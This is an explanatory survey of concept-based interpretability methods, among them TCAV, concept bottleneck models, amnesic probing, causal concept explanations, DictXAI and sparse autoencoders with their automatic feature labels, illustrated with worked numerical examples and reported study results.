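1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations $f_l(x)$ at a chosen layer $l$.
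3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped activations from the random ones.
4. Take the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. This is the concept vector, $v_C^l$.
5. For each photograph of a zebra, find the gradient of the zebra score $h_{l,k}$ with respect to the layer's activations, and take its dot product with the concept vector:

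$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

6. Report the share of zebra photographs, $X_k$, for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

For example, suppose the layer computes only two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the line $3a_1 + 4a_2 = 10$ separates the striped photographs from the others. The vector $(3, 4)$ is perpendicular to this line, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the concept vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. For one photograph of a zebra, the gradient is $(2, -1)$, meaning that the zebra score rises with $a_1$ and falls with $a_2$. The sensitivity is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 0.4$, so if the activations moved by 0.1 in the striped direction, the zebra score would rise by about 0.04. A second photograph has the gradient $(-1, 0.5)$ and a sensitivity of $-0.2$, so a small step towards "striped" would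 lower its zebra score.

If 83 out of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.83. The score does not depend on how large the sensitivities are. If those 83 were all 0.01 and the other 17 were all $-1$, the score would still be 0.83, although the average sensitivity would be about $-0.16$.

A meaningless set of photographs would also produce a vector and a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the score expected from a direction unrelated to the class. An average well below 0.5 also passes, since it means the concept consistently lowers the class score. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for the zebra class but failed the test. Passing the test doesn't mean that a concept matters much. If the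 scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 over 500 runs, an average of 0.53 would pass easily.

Some TCAV results were unsurprising, such as the relevance of red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. Others exposed biases, such as the relevance of "female" to the class "apron". To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. TCAV scores closely tracked the networks' accuracy on this test. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether some of the same networks relied more on the picture or the caption, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

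TCAV also revealed a conflict with medical knowledge in a network that graded diabetic eye disease from level 0 to level 4. It gave a high score at level 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2, and the network did often grade level 1 cases as level 2. A doctor shown the results said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on aneurysms at level 1. As with the ruler in the skin photographs, the explanation was useful because it contradicted what a doctor believed, using a concept the doctor already had.

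### Building the concepts in

Instead of searching a finished model for concepts, developers can train one to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea in which a model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

In one task, $x$ is an X-ray of a knee, $\hat{c}$ contains ten values for features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and $\hat{y}$ is the severity of arthritis. The concepts are part of the computation that produces $\hat{y}$, so this is not strictly a post-hoc explanation.

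A doctor can also correct the predicted concept values. Suppose the second stage were $\hat{y} = 0.5 + 1.2\,c_{\text{spur}} + 0.8\,c_{\text{narrow}}$ and the first stage gave 0.9 for a spur and 0.2 for narrowing. The predicted severity would be 1.74. If a radiologist saw that the "spur" was a flaw in the image, they could set its value to 0, and the prediction would fall to 0.66. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with those radiologists had recorded. Correcting only two concepts reduced the typical error (the root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

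Editing a concept value shows how the model's answer depends on that value, which may differ from how the disease works. For example, swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it. A model could still use swelling to predict severity, so changing the swelling value would change the prediction, even though reducing a patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network, with an error of 0.418 compared with 0.441. In a second task, identifying 200 species of birds from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the concepts from the ordinary networks with linear probes. The probes got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. They conclude that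 if developers know which concepts practitioners use, it helps to train the model on those concepts rather than look for them afterwards.

### Where the lists come from

Bottleneck models need someone to label the concepts in the training data, which is expensive. Kim and colleagues needed far less labeled data for TCAV, in one case only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes several later ways to reduce the work, including adding concepts to a model that has already been trained and using language models to propose and refine the list of concepts.

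Concepts can also come from an existing knowledge base. *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) uses a hierarchy of about 1.86 million categories taken from Wikipedia. Its method, concept induction, takes two groups of examples and searches for the categories that come closest to covering everything in one group and nothing in the other. When given the names of objects in two groups of photographs, such as bedrooms and parks, it returned up to seven categories that distinguished the groups.

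In 87% of comparisons, participants judged these lists more accurate than lists the method made after the researchers shuffled the photographs between groups. But participants also preferred lists written by people to the method's lists 87% of the time, so a huge vocabulary evidently doesn't ensure that a method will pick the words a person would.

The method describes how two groups of images differ. It never examines a network's activations, and this experiment involved no real classifier. If the images a skin classifier labeled "melanoma" contained more rulers than those it labeled "harmless", the method might return "measuring instruments" whether or not the classifier had used the rulers. The result would be a reasonable hypothesis to test on the model.

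### Present in the activations, but unused

A probe can find a concept that makes no difference to the model's answer. For instance, a network that identifies dogs might compute whether there is grass in the picture but not use that result in its answer. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) points out that a probe can sometimes beat chance even when the property it tests for is meaningless noise. *Before the Choice* (2026), which reviews the controls for this problem, cites a 2021 result by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can be highly accurate on properties a model does not need for its task.

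One control is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those as on the real concept, its accuracy may come from its own ability to memorise. This control shows whether the probe is trustworthy, but the model may still not use a concept that passes it.

Elazar and colleagues therefore remove the concept and see what changes. With a probe direction $v$ of length 1, one step of the removal is

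$$\tilde{h} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

which leaves nothing along that direction. For the activations $h = (4, 3)$ and the striped vector $(0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 4.8 and the result is $(1.12, -0.84)$. A new probe might still find the concept along another direction, so researchers repeat the step until probes fail. They then pass the altered activations through the rest of the model. Elazar and colleagues used this procedure to erase information such as parts of speech from a language model and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property turned out to be a poor guide to whether the model used it.

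*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, notes that erasure, which tests whether a model needs a concept, assumes that researchers can remove the concept without damaging anything else. The survey contrasts erasure with activation patching, which tests whether the concept is enough to produce the behaviour. In patching, researchers copy the part of the activations that carries the concept from one input into another. If the output shifts towards the concept, the copied part contains information the model uses.

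This problem affects TCAV less than a plain probe, because TCAV's gradient measures an effect on the output. However, the gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, and a concept may slightly raise the output score for every image without ever determining the model's answer.

### Biased examples and shared directions

A concept vector represents whatever distinguishes the chosen examples from the random ones, which may not be what its name suggests. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and ranked pictures of stripes by how well they matched it. The top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the executives wore suits. A reader told that a network is sensitive to "CEO" would probably think of status or authority rather than suits.

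They address this by sorting new images with each vector and checking whether the top results show the intended concept. The statistical test can't replace this check because it varies only the random photographs. The concept photographs stay the same, so a bias in them will appear in all 500 runs and look like a consistent result.

Even well-chosen examples may not separate concepts that tend to occur together. Kim and colleagues found that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar vectors. Suppose a skin classifier has the concept vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ for a ragged border and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for a ruler. If its melanoma score depends only on the ruler direction, with gradient $(0.8, 0.6)$, its sensitivity to the border is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96$, almost the same as its sensitivity of 1 to the ruler. A dermatologist who tested only for ragged borders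 would get a strong result that agreed with their beliefs, even though the classifier was using the ruler.

Simple erasure would not correct the mistake. If the activations lie along the ruler direction, removing the border direction also removes about 92% of their strength along the ruler direction. The melanoma score would drop, and the dermatologist would again conclude that the border mattered. This kind of overlap may partly explain why TCAV missed the right skin feature in some of Rahman and colleagues' classifiers.

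Kim and colleagues suggest comparing related concepts by training the linear classifier to separate border photographs from ruler photographs rather than from random ones. The resulting vector reflects the difference between the two. But analysts have to suspect the ruler first, and they have little reason to look for another explanation if the first result fits their beliefs.

### Leaks through the bottleneck

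A bottleneck model may not avoid these problems, even though its answer depends only on the concept values. Those values are usually decimal numbers, which can carry information beyond the concept. Suppose the score for a bone spur tends to be 0.90 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.92 in X-rays from another, where patients are sicker. A radiologist would read both as "spur present", but the second stage could learn to use the difference to tell the hospitals apart.

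The risk depends on how developers train the two stages. In joint training, they minimise the error in the answer and the errors in the concepts together:

$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the concept values can diverge from the concepts they are named after if that improves the answer. With $\lambda = 0.01$ on the X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the answers slightly worse. Correct information about the knee should have helped, so the second stage had apparently learned to rely on something other than the named concepts.

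*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) criticised the first stage too. It used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the input affected each concept and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This finding depends on how reliable those methods are. Koh and colleagues' results also suggest that the first stage can use the wrong evidence. They pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training and then changed the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models got the species wrong 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the ordinary network, but their error rate on the bird attributes was about 7%, roughly twice the rate on the original photographs. Since the birds had not changed, the models had probably learned to recognise some attributes partly from the backgrounds.

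One remedy is to train the stages separately. The second stage then learns from the true concept values, so it cannot learn a hidden code. On the X-rays, this version was slightly less accurate than the others when no concepts were corrected, but more accurate once all ten were. Even with separate training, the first stage can still use the scenery to predict concepts.

If the list of concepts leaves out one the task requires, developers can add a direct path from the input to the answer. Koh and colleagues warn that editing a concept's value then no longer has a clear meaning. For example, a radiologist could set "spur" to 0 while the direct path still responded to the spur in the image.

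### Changing the concept in the picture

Recent work has returned to the problem of correlated concepts. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, change a concept in the input and run the whole classifier again. Their system has a causal model of how the concepts affect one another and an image generator that redraws a photograph to match new concept values. The main measure is the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that changing a concept $z$ to $z'$ would change the classifier's answer from $\hat{y}$ to $\hat{y}'$:

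$$P(\hat{y}_{do(z = z')} = \hat{y}' \mid z, \hat{y})$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the concept rather than observing it. The researchers tried this on a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as young or old. For people it had labelled young, giving them grey hair changed the label with a probability of 0.318, and adding glasses changed it with a probability of 0.002. The probability for grey hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women.

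They also compared their measure with TCAV on a classifier of "attractiveness", using faces that it had labelled unattractive.

| Change to the face | Women: TCAV | Women: sufficiency | Men: TCAV | Men: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.034 | 0.977 | 0.003 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.214 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 0.574 | 0.714 | 0.147 |
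| Add a pointy nose | 0.660 | 0.350 | 0.646 | 0.306 |

The two measures can differ without contradicting each other. TCAV counts the images whose score would rise at all, and sufficiency counts those whose label would change, so a concept that slightly raises the score of every image would score high on TCAV and low on sufficiency. The eyebrow results are harder to reconcile, because TCAV favours adding the arch and sufficiency favours removing it. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that TCAV picked up other features that go with arched eyebrows in the photographs.

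However, their own figures depend on the generator. It drew grey hair poorly, and when changing something else, it could also make a nearly old person look slightly younger or a very young person look older. These errors may have changed some labels. The causal model also depends partly on judgement. In the example, the researchers used a language model to help decide which concepts cause which, and they stress that real uses need expert knowledge.

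Changing one concept may change others, so it matters whether an explanation treats concepts as independent. In one model, makeup affects whether a woman's nose looks pointy and her eyebrows look arched. Adding makeup changed the label from unattractive to attractive with a probability of 0.410 when these effects were included, and 0.353 when the concepts were treated as independent.

Bjøru and colleagues warn against choosing concepts based on what a classifier should use, because the list might then leave out whatever the classifier is doing wrong. They add that explanations may seem easier to understand when they fit people's expectations, so a method that favors understandable explanations can end up favoring those that agree with people's beliefs.

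### Minimal sets of concepts

Testing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier labels a lesion "melanoma" if it detects either a ragged border or a ruler, and a photograph contains both. Erasing only one of them doesn't change the label, because the other is still there, so someone who tested each separately would conclude that neither mattered.

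*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) searches for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set (one from which no concept can be dropped) that preserves the prediction when all other concepts on the list are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For the photograph above, the abductive explanations are {border} and {ruler}, and the only contrastive explanation is {border, ruler}.

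Their concept vectors come from CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. The vector for "harbour", for example, is an average over captions that mention harbours. Linear maps carry the classifier's activations into that space and back. They compare three methods for erasing concepts. One of them, LEACE, prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Another, which they designed, removes the chosen concepts but keeps the strength of every other concept on the list the same.

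Keeping the other concepts fixed deals with the overlap between border and ruler, but it can require a large change to the activations. If the activations equal the ruler vector from the earlier two-vector example, the only point with no border and the same amount of ruler is about $(2.86, -2.14)$. That point is more than three and a half times as far from zero as the original, and a network may behave oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces.

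With 300 concepts there are $2^{300}$ possible sets, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. They can then test each candidate set with a single run of the model's final stage. They often found hundreds of valid explanations for one image, but a few short ones covered most cases. For most of the behaviours they studied, such as correctly recognising cars, ten or fewer explanations covered every image.

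Some of these explanations were sensible, such as "harbour" for ships and "forest" for deer, although both name the surroundings. Others were strange, such as one for "ship" that combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea, or "fairy", which was among the common explanations for farmland. The classifiers may have used odd cues, but the translation to CLIP's space may also have caused errors. The researchers suggest this as a reason why one type of network produced more implausible explanations than the others.

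When a prediction has many valid explanations, a person may see only one that matches their beliefs, even if every explanation is faithful. A dermatologist shown only {border}, for example, would correctly learn that the border was enough for the prediction, but not that the ruler alone would also have been enough.

### Dictionaries built without the model

All the methods that use activations inherit the difficulty of saying what a direction in a network means. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, avoid it by defining concepts in the input, before anyone looks at the model. Their method, DictXAI, begins with a dictionary of patterns $d_1, \dots, d_K$ and writes each input as a sum of a few of them:

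$$x = d_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ are mostly zero, and $d_0$ is the part of the input that the dictionary doesn't capture. Because the sum equals the original input, the model's answer stays the same. The method then divides the answer among the patterns. The simplest way is to subtract one weighted pattern from the input and measure how much the answer changes, $R_j = f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j)$. Other attribution methods also work.

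The patterns in the dictionary can come from formulas or laboratory measurements. For a study of mixed bacteria, Schnake and colleagues grew 23 microbes separately and used their measured profiles, so each entry corresponded to a known organism. An algorithm can also learn the patterns from data, but nobody has named those in advance.

In a study of heart recordings, a dictionary of waveforms added to what a heatmap showed. The researchers trained a network to classify the QRS complex, the main spike of each heartbeat, as narrow or wide, and it was right 95% of the time. A heatmap marked the spikes, as any cardiologist would expect, but didn't show how the network distinguished the two classes. Using a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms of different widths and positions, DictXAI suggested that the network mainly detected wide spikes and classified the complex as narrow when it detected none.

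The researchers therefore predicted that moderate noise would hide the wide spikes and push the network towards "narrow". When they added noise, the output shifted that way, although extreme noise reversed the trend. The error would be dangerous in practice, since a noisy recording could make a patient with a conduction problem appear normal.

They also tested DictXAI on handwritten digits, after adding a mark to every training image of a 6. Removing the patterns that overlapped the mark and retraining brought accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean images. The researchers supplied the mark's location, so the experiment shows that the dictionary could separate the mark from the digit, but not that a person would have noticed it.

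DictXAI does not yet work on raw text or images of varying sizes, and a detailed dictionary becomes very large as inputs grow. The method also depends on the dictionary having the right entries. If a sample contains a microbe that nobody has measured, the microbe's signal may end up in $d_0$. Suitable attribution methods give $d_0$ its own share of the prediction. A large share would show that the model relies on something missing from the dictionary, but would not identify it.

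## How are concepts found in a model when nobody has named them?

Someone who suspects that a skin classifier uses rulers can test it for rulers, but the classifier may also use something nobody thought to test for. To find such things, researchers first look for recurring patterns in the model's activations and then name them. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, divides this procedure into four steps.

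1. Split the model at a chosen layer, run many inputs through the first part and record the activations.
2. Learn a dictionary of patterns that can be added together to rebuild those activations.
3. Give each pattern a label that people can understand, usually by looking at the inputs where it is strongest.
4. Estimate how much each pattern contributes to the model's output.

This method first uses human concepts at step 3, after the patterns are fixed, whereas concept vectors start from examples that a person has chosen and named.

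### Clustering and matrix factorisation

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published an early method that uses clustering to sort activations into groups and treats each group as a concept. Each activation belongs to only one group, so a patch of a photograph that shows both fur and grass has to count as one or the other.

Matrix factorisation allows mixtures. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe a 2021 method called ICE, which collects the activations at every position in a set of images into a table $Z$ and approximates it as

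$$Z \approx HU$$

where no number in $H$ or $U$ is negative. Each row of $U$ is a pattern, and each row of $H$ gives the amount of every pattern at one position. The user decides how many patterns to look for, then names each one by looking at the image regions where it is strongest.

### Sparse autoencoders

A network may use far more concepts than a layer has numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, it manages this by giving each concept a direction in activation space and using only a few of them for any one input. That would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, and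 a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which makes it costly to use many features at once.

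For a toy example, take a layer with two numbers and a dictionary with three features, whose directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The activation is $x = (2.2, 1.6)$, and the biases are 0. Suppose that the encoder computes $x_1 - 0.75x_2 = 1$ for the first feature, $1.25x_2 = 2$ for the second and $-x_1 + 0.5x_2 = -1.4$ for the third, which ReLU changes to 0. The decoder then gives

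$$\hat{x} = 1 \times (1, 0) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)$$

The autoencoder has split one activation into two features with no error. The values $(2.2, 1, 1)$ would rebuild $x$ equally well, but they add up to 4.2 instead of 3, so the penalty favours the two-feature version. The penalty also makes training push feature values slightly below their accurate level. With $\lambda = 0.1$, lowering the first value from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values.

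The loss does not reward a feature for matching a human concept. If someone later named the first two features "ruler" and "ragged border", they would choose those names by looking at photographs, and the names would not have affected the training.

### Splitting and overlapping features

The number of features in the dictionary affects which patterns it contains. The AI company Anthropic trained autoencoders of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, recount that the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. This is called feature splitting, and it can also divide a concept less naturally. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give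 the example of "striped belly", which might split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. In a related fault, feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on some cases because a more specific feature activates on them instead.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes these faults by treating a concept as the set of its examples and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. Finding a feature for a concept and finding a name for a feature are then different tasks that can have different answers. If a feature activates on every picture of a tiger and every picture of a car, a search for "tiger" will find it, but "tiger" would be the wrong name for it.

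Some concepts may have no matching feature. In the standard autoencoder, each feature activates on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The region where several features are all active is smaller, but it also has no dents or holes. If the activations for penguins lie among those for other birds, no such combination can pick out "birds other than penguins" exactly.

### Writing a label and scoring it

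Researchers usually use a language model to name features, because there can be thousands or millions of them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave a model 40 short passages that activated a feature, with the activating words marked, and prompted it for a brief description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features. A second model then uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on other text. In simulation scoring, it predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. In detection scoring, it identifies which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it receives passages with certain words marked and predicts whether those words activate the feature.

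A label can describe a feature's strongest activations well and its weaker ones badly. A feature might activate, for example, on ten phrases in a small collection, most strongly on "interest rate", "mortgage rate", "exchange rate" and "tax rate", and more weakly on "heart rate", "birth rate", "frame rate", "crime rate", "success rate" and "at any rate". A model shown only the top four might label the feature "financial rates", although the feature responds to the word "rate" in any sense. The label gets all eight phrases right in a test on those four and four unrelated ones, but in a test on all ten and ten unrelated ones it misses the weaker six and gets 14 out of 20. Neither test would reveal that the label wrongly covers "overdraft fee" unless the unrelated phrases included something similar.

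Paulo and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Labels based only on the top examples were concise and accurate for those examples but missed much of what activated the feature. When the labels were based on examples of every strength, they were sometimes too vague to be useful. An early paper on the method, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), also reports scores on randomly chosen text to check whether labels written from the top examples fit the full range of activations.

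The scores are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models, then repeated this with different text, different example passages, a different model writing the labels, or the same labels reworded. These choices affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. For simulation scores in the smaller model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but on three of the four scores, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another little or no more than they would by chance. Someone who selects the best-labelled features for closer study may therefore be choosing largely at random. Detection was the most stable score overall, while fuzzing was unreliable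 even when only the wording of the label changed.

### Comparisons with random baselines

High scores alone don't show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned, because labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models, especially in the larger models, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

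The features of the random models tended to activate on one word or a few. Even a random network treats the same word consistently, so "the word *coffee*" can be an accurate label for a feature that reflects no learning. In trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular words, but the scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing, which van der Ben's team later found unreliable, but Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a detection score.

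Korznikov's team kept a trained model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In their closest baseline, the decoder's directions started at random and had to stay near their starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
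| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "near random" baseline had considerable room to adapt, because each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees and the encoder could still learn freely. Stricter baselines did worse. One design rebuilt only 58% of the variation when the decoder was completely fixed, and only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7 when the encoder's weights were fixed. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders, and the results don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing. But a dictionary can evidently reach a label score of 0.87 while staying close to its random start.

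They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems true of real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions while rebuilding about 71% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common directions but missed the rare ones. If real models behave similarly, a dictionary could rebuild a skin classifier's activations well and still have no feature for an artefact that appears in one photograph in a thousand.

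### Testing features against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues avoided automatic labels by using photographs whose contents people had already recorded. One collection shows birds, with 312 attributes such as the colour and pattern of each part. The other shows everyday scenes with a list of the objects in them. For each attribute, the researchers looked for features that were active on the same photographs, and measured the match with the $F_1$ score:

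$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of photographs where the attribute is present and the feature active, $FP$ the number where only the feature is active and $FN$ the number where only the attribute is present. Suppose ten birds have striped bellies, and one feature is active on six of them and nowhere else. Its score is $12/(12 + 0 + 4) = 0.75$. A second feature is active on three of the remaining four and on one bird without stripes. If the attribute counts as detected when either feature is active, the score rises to $18/(18 + 1 + 1) = 0.9$. Klotz's team combined up to three features per attribute. This consistently worked better than using one, which suggests that autoencoders do split human concepts across features.

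A good match could still be a coincidence, since a feature that detects reeds would match any attribute common among marsh birds. So the team used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as a plain belly to a striped one, and checked the results by hand. If the matches are right, this edit should switch on the features matched to "striped" and switch off those matched to "plain". If the "striped" features switched on in 40% of image pairs and the "plain" features switched off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score would be $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$.

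Both measures distinguished a trained autoencoder from an untrained one, the kind of check that automatic label scores had failed. The untrained autoencoder matched the annotations clearly less well, and its score for the edited images was close to zero. Two widely used measures of feature consistency did not reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

The two measures sometimes gave different results. Klotz's team tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features and corrected for the additional matches that a larger dictionary will contain by chance. For TopK autoencoders trained on the birds, the match with annotations improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. The team recommends moderate sizes. Even the best dictionaries matched the annotations much less well than linear probes trained on the same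 activations, so the activations contained information about belly patterns that the autoencoder had not isolated.

This test scores features only on how well they match concepts that someone has annotated, so a feature that consistently detects a real but unnamed pattern would count as a failure.

### Coffee, coffins and noisy features

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt looked for cases where feature labels fail in a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available autoencoders and automatic labels. One feature, labelled "references to coffee", activated on coffee but also on "coffin", because the model reads text in fragments and both words contain the fragment "coff". To check that the feature affected the output, the researchers turned it down and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The unaltered model soon mentioned a coffin, while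 the altered one used "casket" instead. The altered model could still write about burial, so turning the feature down had evidently suppressed a string of letters.

Another feature, supposedly for Morocco, activated on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "climate change" was active on more than 96% of all text fragments. A single layer had five features with coffee-related labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". The researchers drew up ten terms to suit each label, and the intended feature responded most to its own list in only two of the five cases.

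Other labels fit their features well. A different coffee feature activated on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. Features for sadness and for hypothetical phrases such as "would have" also behaved as their labels described. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show what can go wrong with labels but not how often it does.

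Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They built a tool for checking labels, which three experts used to sort all 16,384 features from one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with three labels from different language models, the labels' scores and a selection of passages that activate it. In about two hours, each expert gave a final verdict on 85 to 106 features, and a classifier trained on their judgements sorted the rest.

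| Verdict | Share of features, across the three experts |
|---|---|
| The labels describe the feature well | 45–51% |
| The feature has no coherent pattern to describe | 43–46% |
| There is a pattern, but the labels miss it | 5–9% |
| The feature is one half of an arbitrary split | Under 1% |

On these figures, most failures came from the autoencoder, and a better label-writer would not fix them. In one arbitrary split, a feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. That feature's label, "references to 'state'", was accurate, and an expert found the fault only by comparing the two features.

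The percentages are rough. One of the researchers labelled a reference set of 233 features with help from a language model. Each expert's complete sorting scored between 0.37 and 0.41 against this set, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while a simple rule based on the automatic scores got 0.36. Most of the experts' errors came from the classifier, and combining all three experts raised the result to 0.62. But the experts were much better than the rule at spotting features with no pattern, 58% of which the rule classified as well explained.

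The order in which people see the evidence may also affect their judgments. Two of the experts studied the activating passages before reading the labels. The third often read the labels first, and later changed three verdicts from inadequate to well explained. In one of these cases the label was "missing", and the expert found the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted". The researchers attribute the changes to anchoring, in which a suggested answer influences what a person then finds, though this may have been a genuine discovery.

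### From when a feature activates to what it does

Labels of this kind describe the inputs that activate a feature, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore used the model's weights to work out which words each feature makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features in each layer, on average, promoted a coherent group of words, such as "frozen", "ice" and "chilled". The exact share depends on their thresholds.

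They then tested some of these features by switching them off. Switching off one of these features changed the score of its top word more than switching off a similarly strong feature without a coherent group in 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer. The other features may still do something useful, such as directing the model's attention to particular places in the text, but a topic label would not describe what they do.

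Strengthening a feature can also have unexpected results. Ronge's team strengthened a tennis feature while the model completed "My favorite sport is". Without the change, the model's answer was baseball. A small increase changed it to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis.

### Completeness guarantees

Another way to assess a dictionary is to ask whether it accounts for the whole output. Kůr and colleagues prove several results about this. Write the model as $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ computes the activations and $g$ turns them into an output. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction gives a slightly different model, $f_A$. If $g$ never magnifies a change in the activations by more than a factor $L_g$, then

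$$\text{error in the output} \le L_g \times \text{error in the reconstruction}$$

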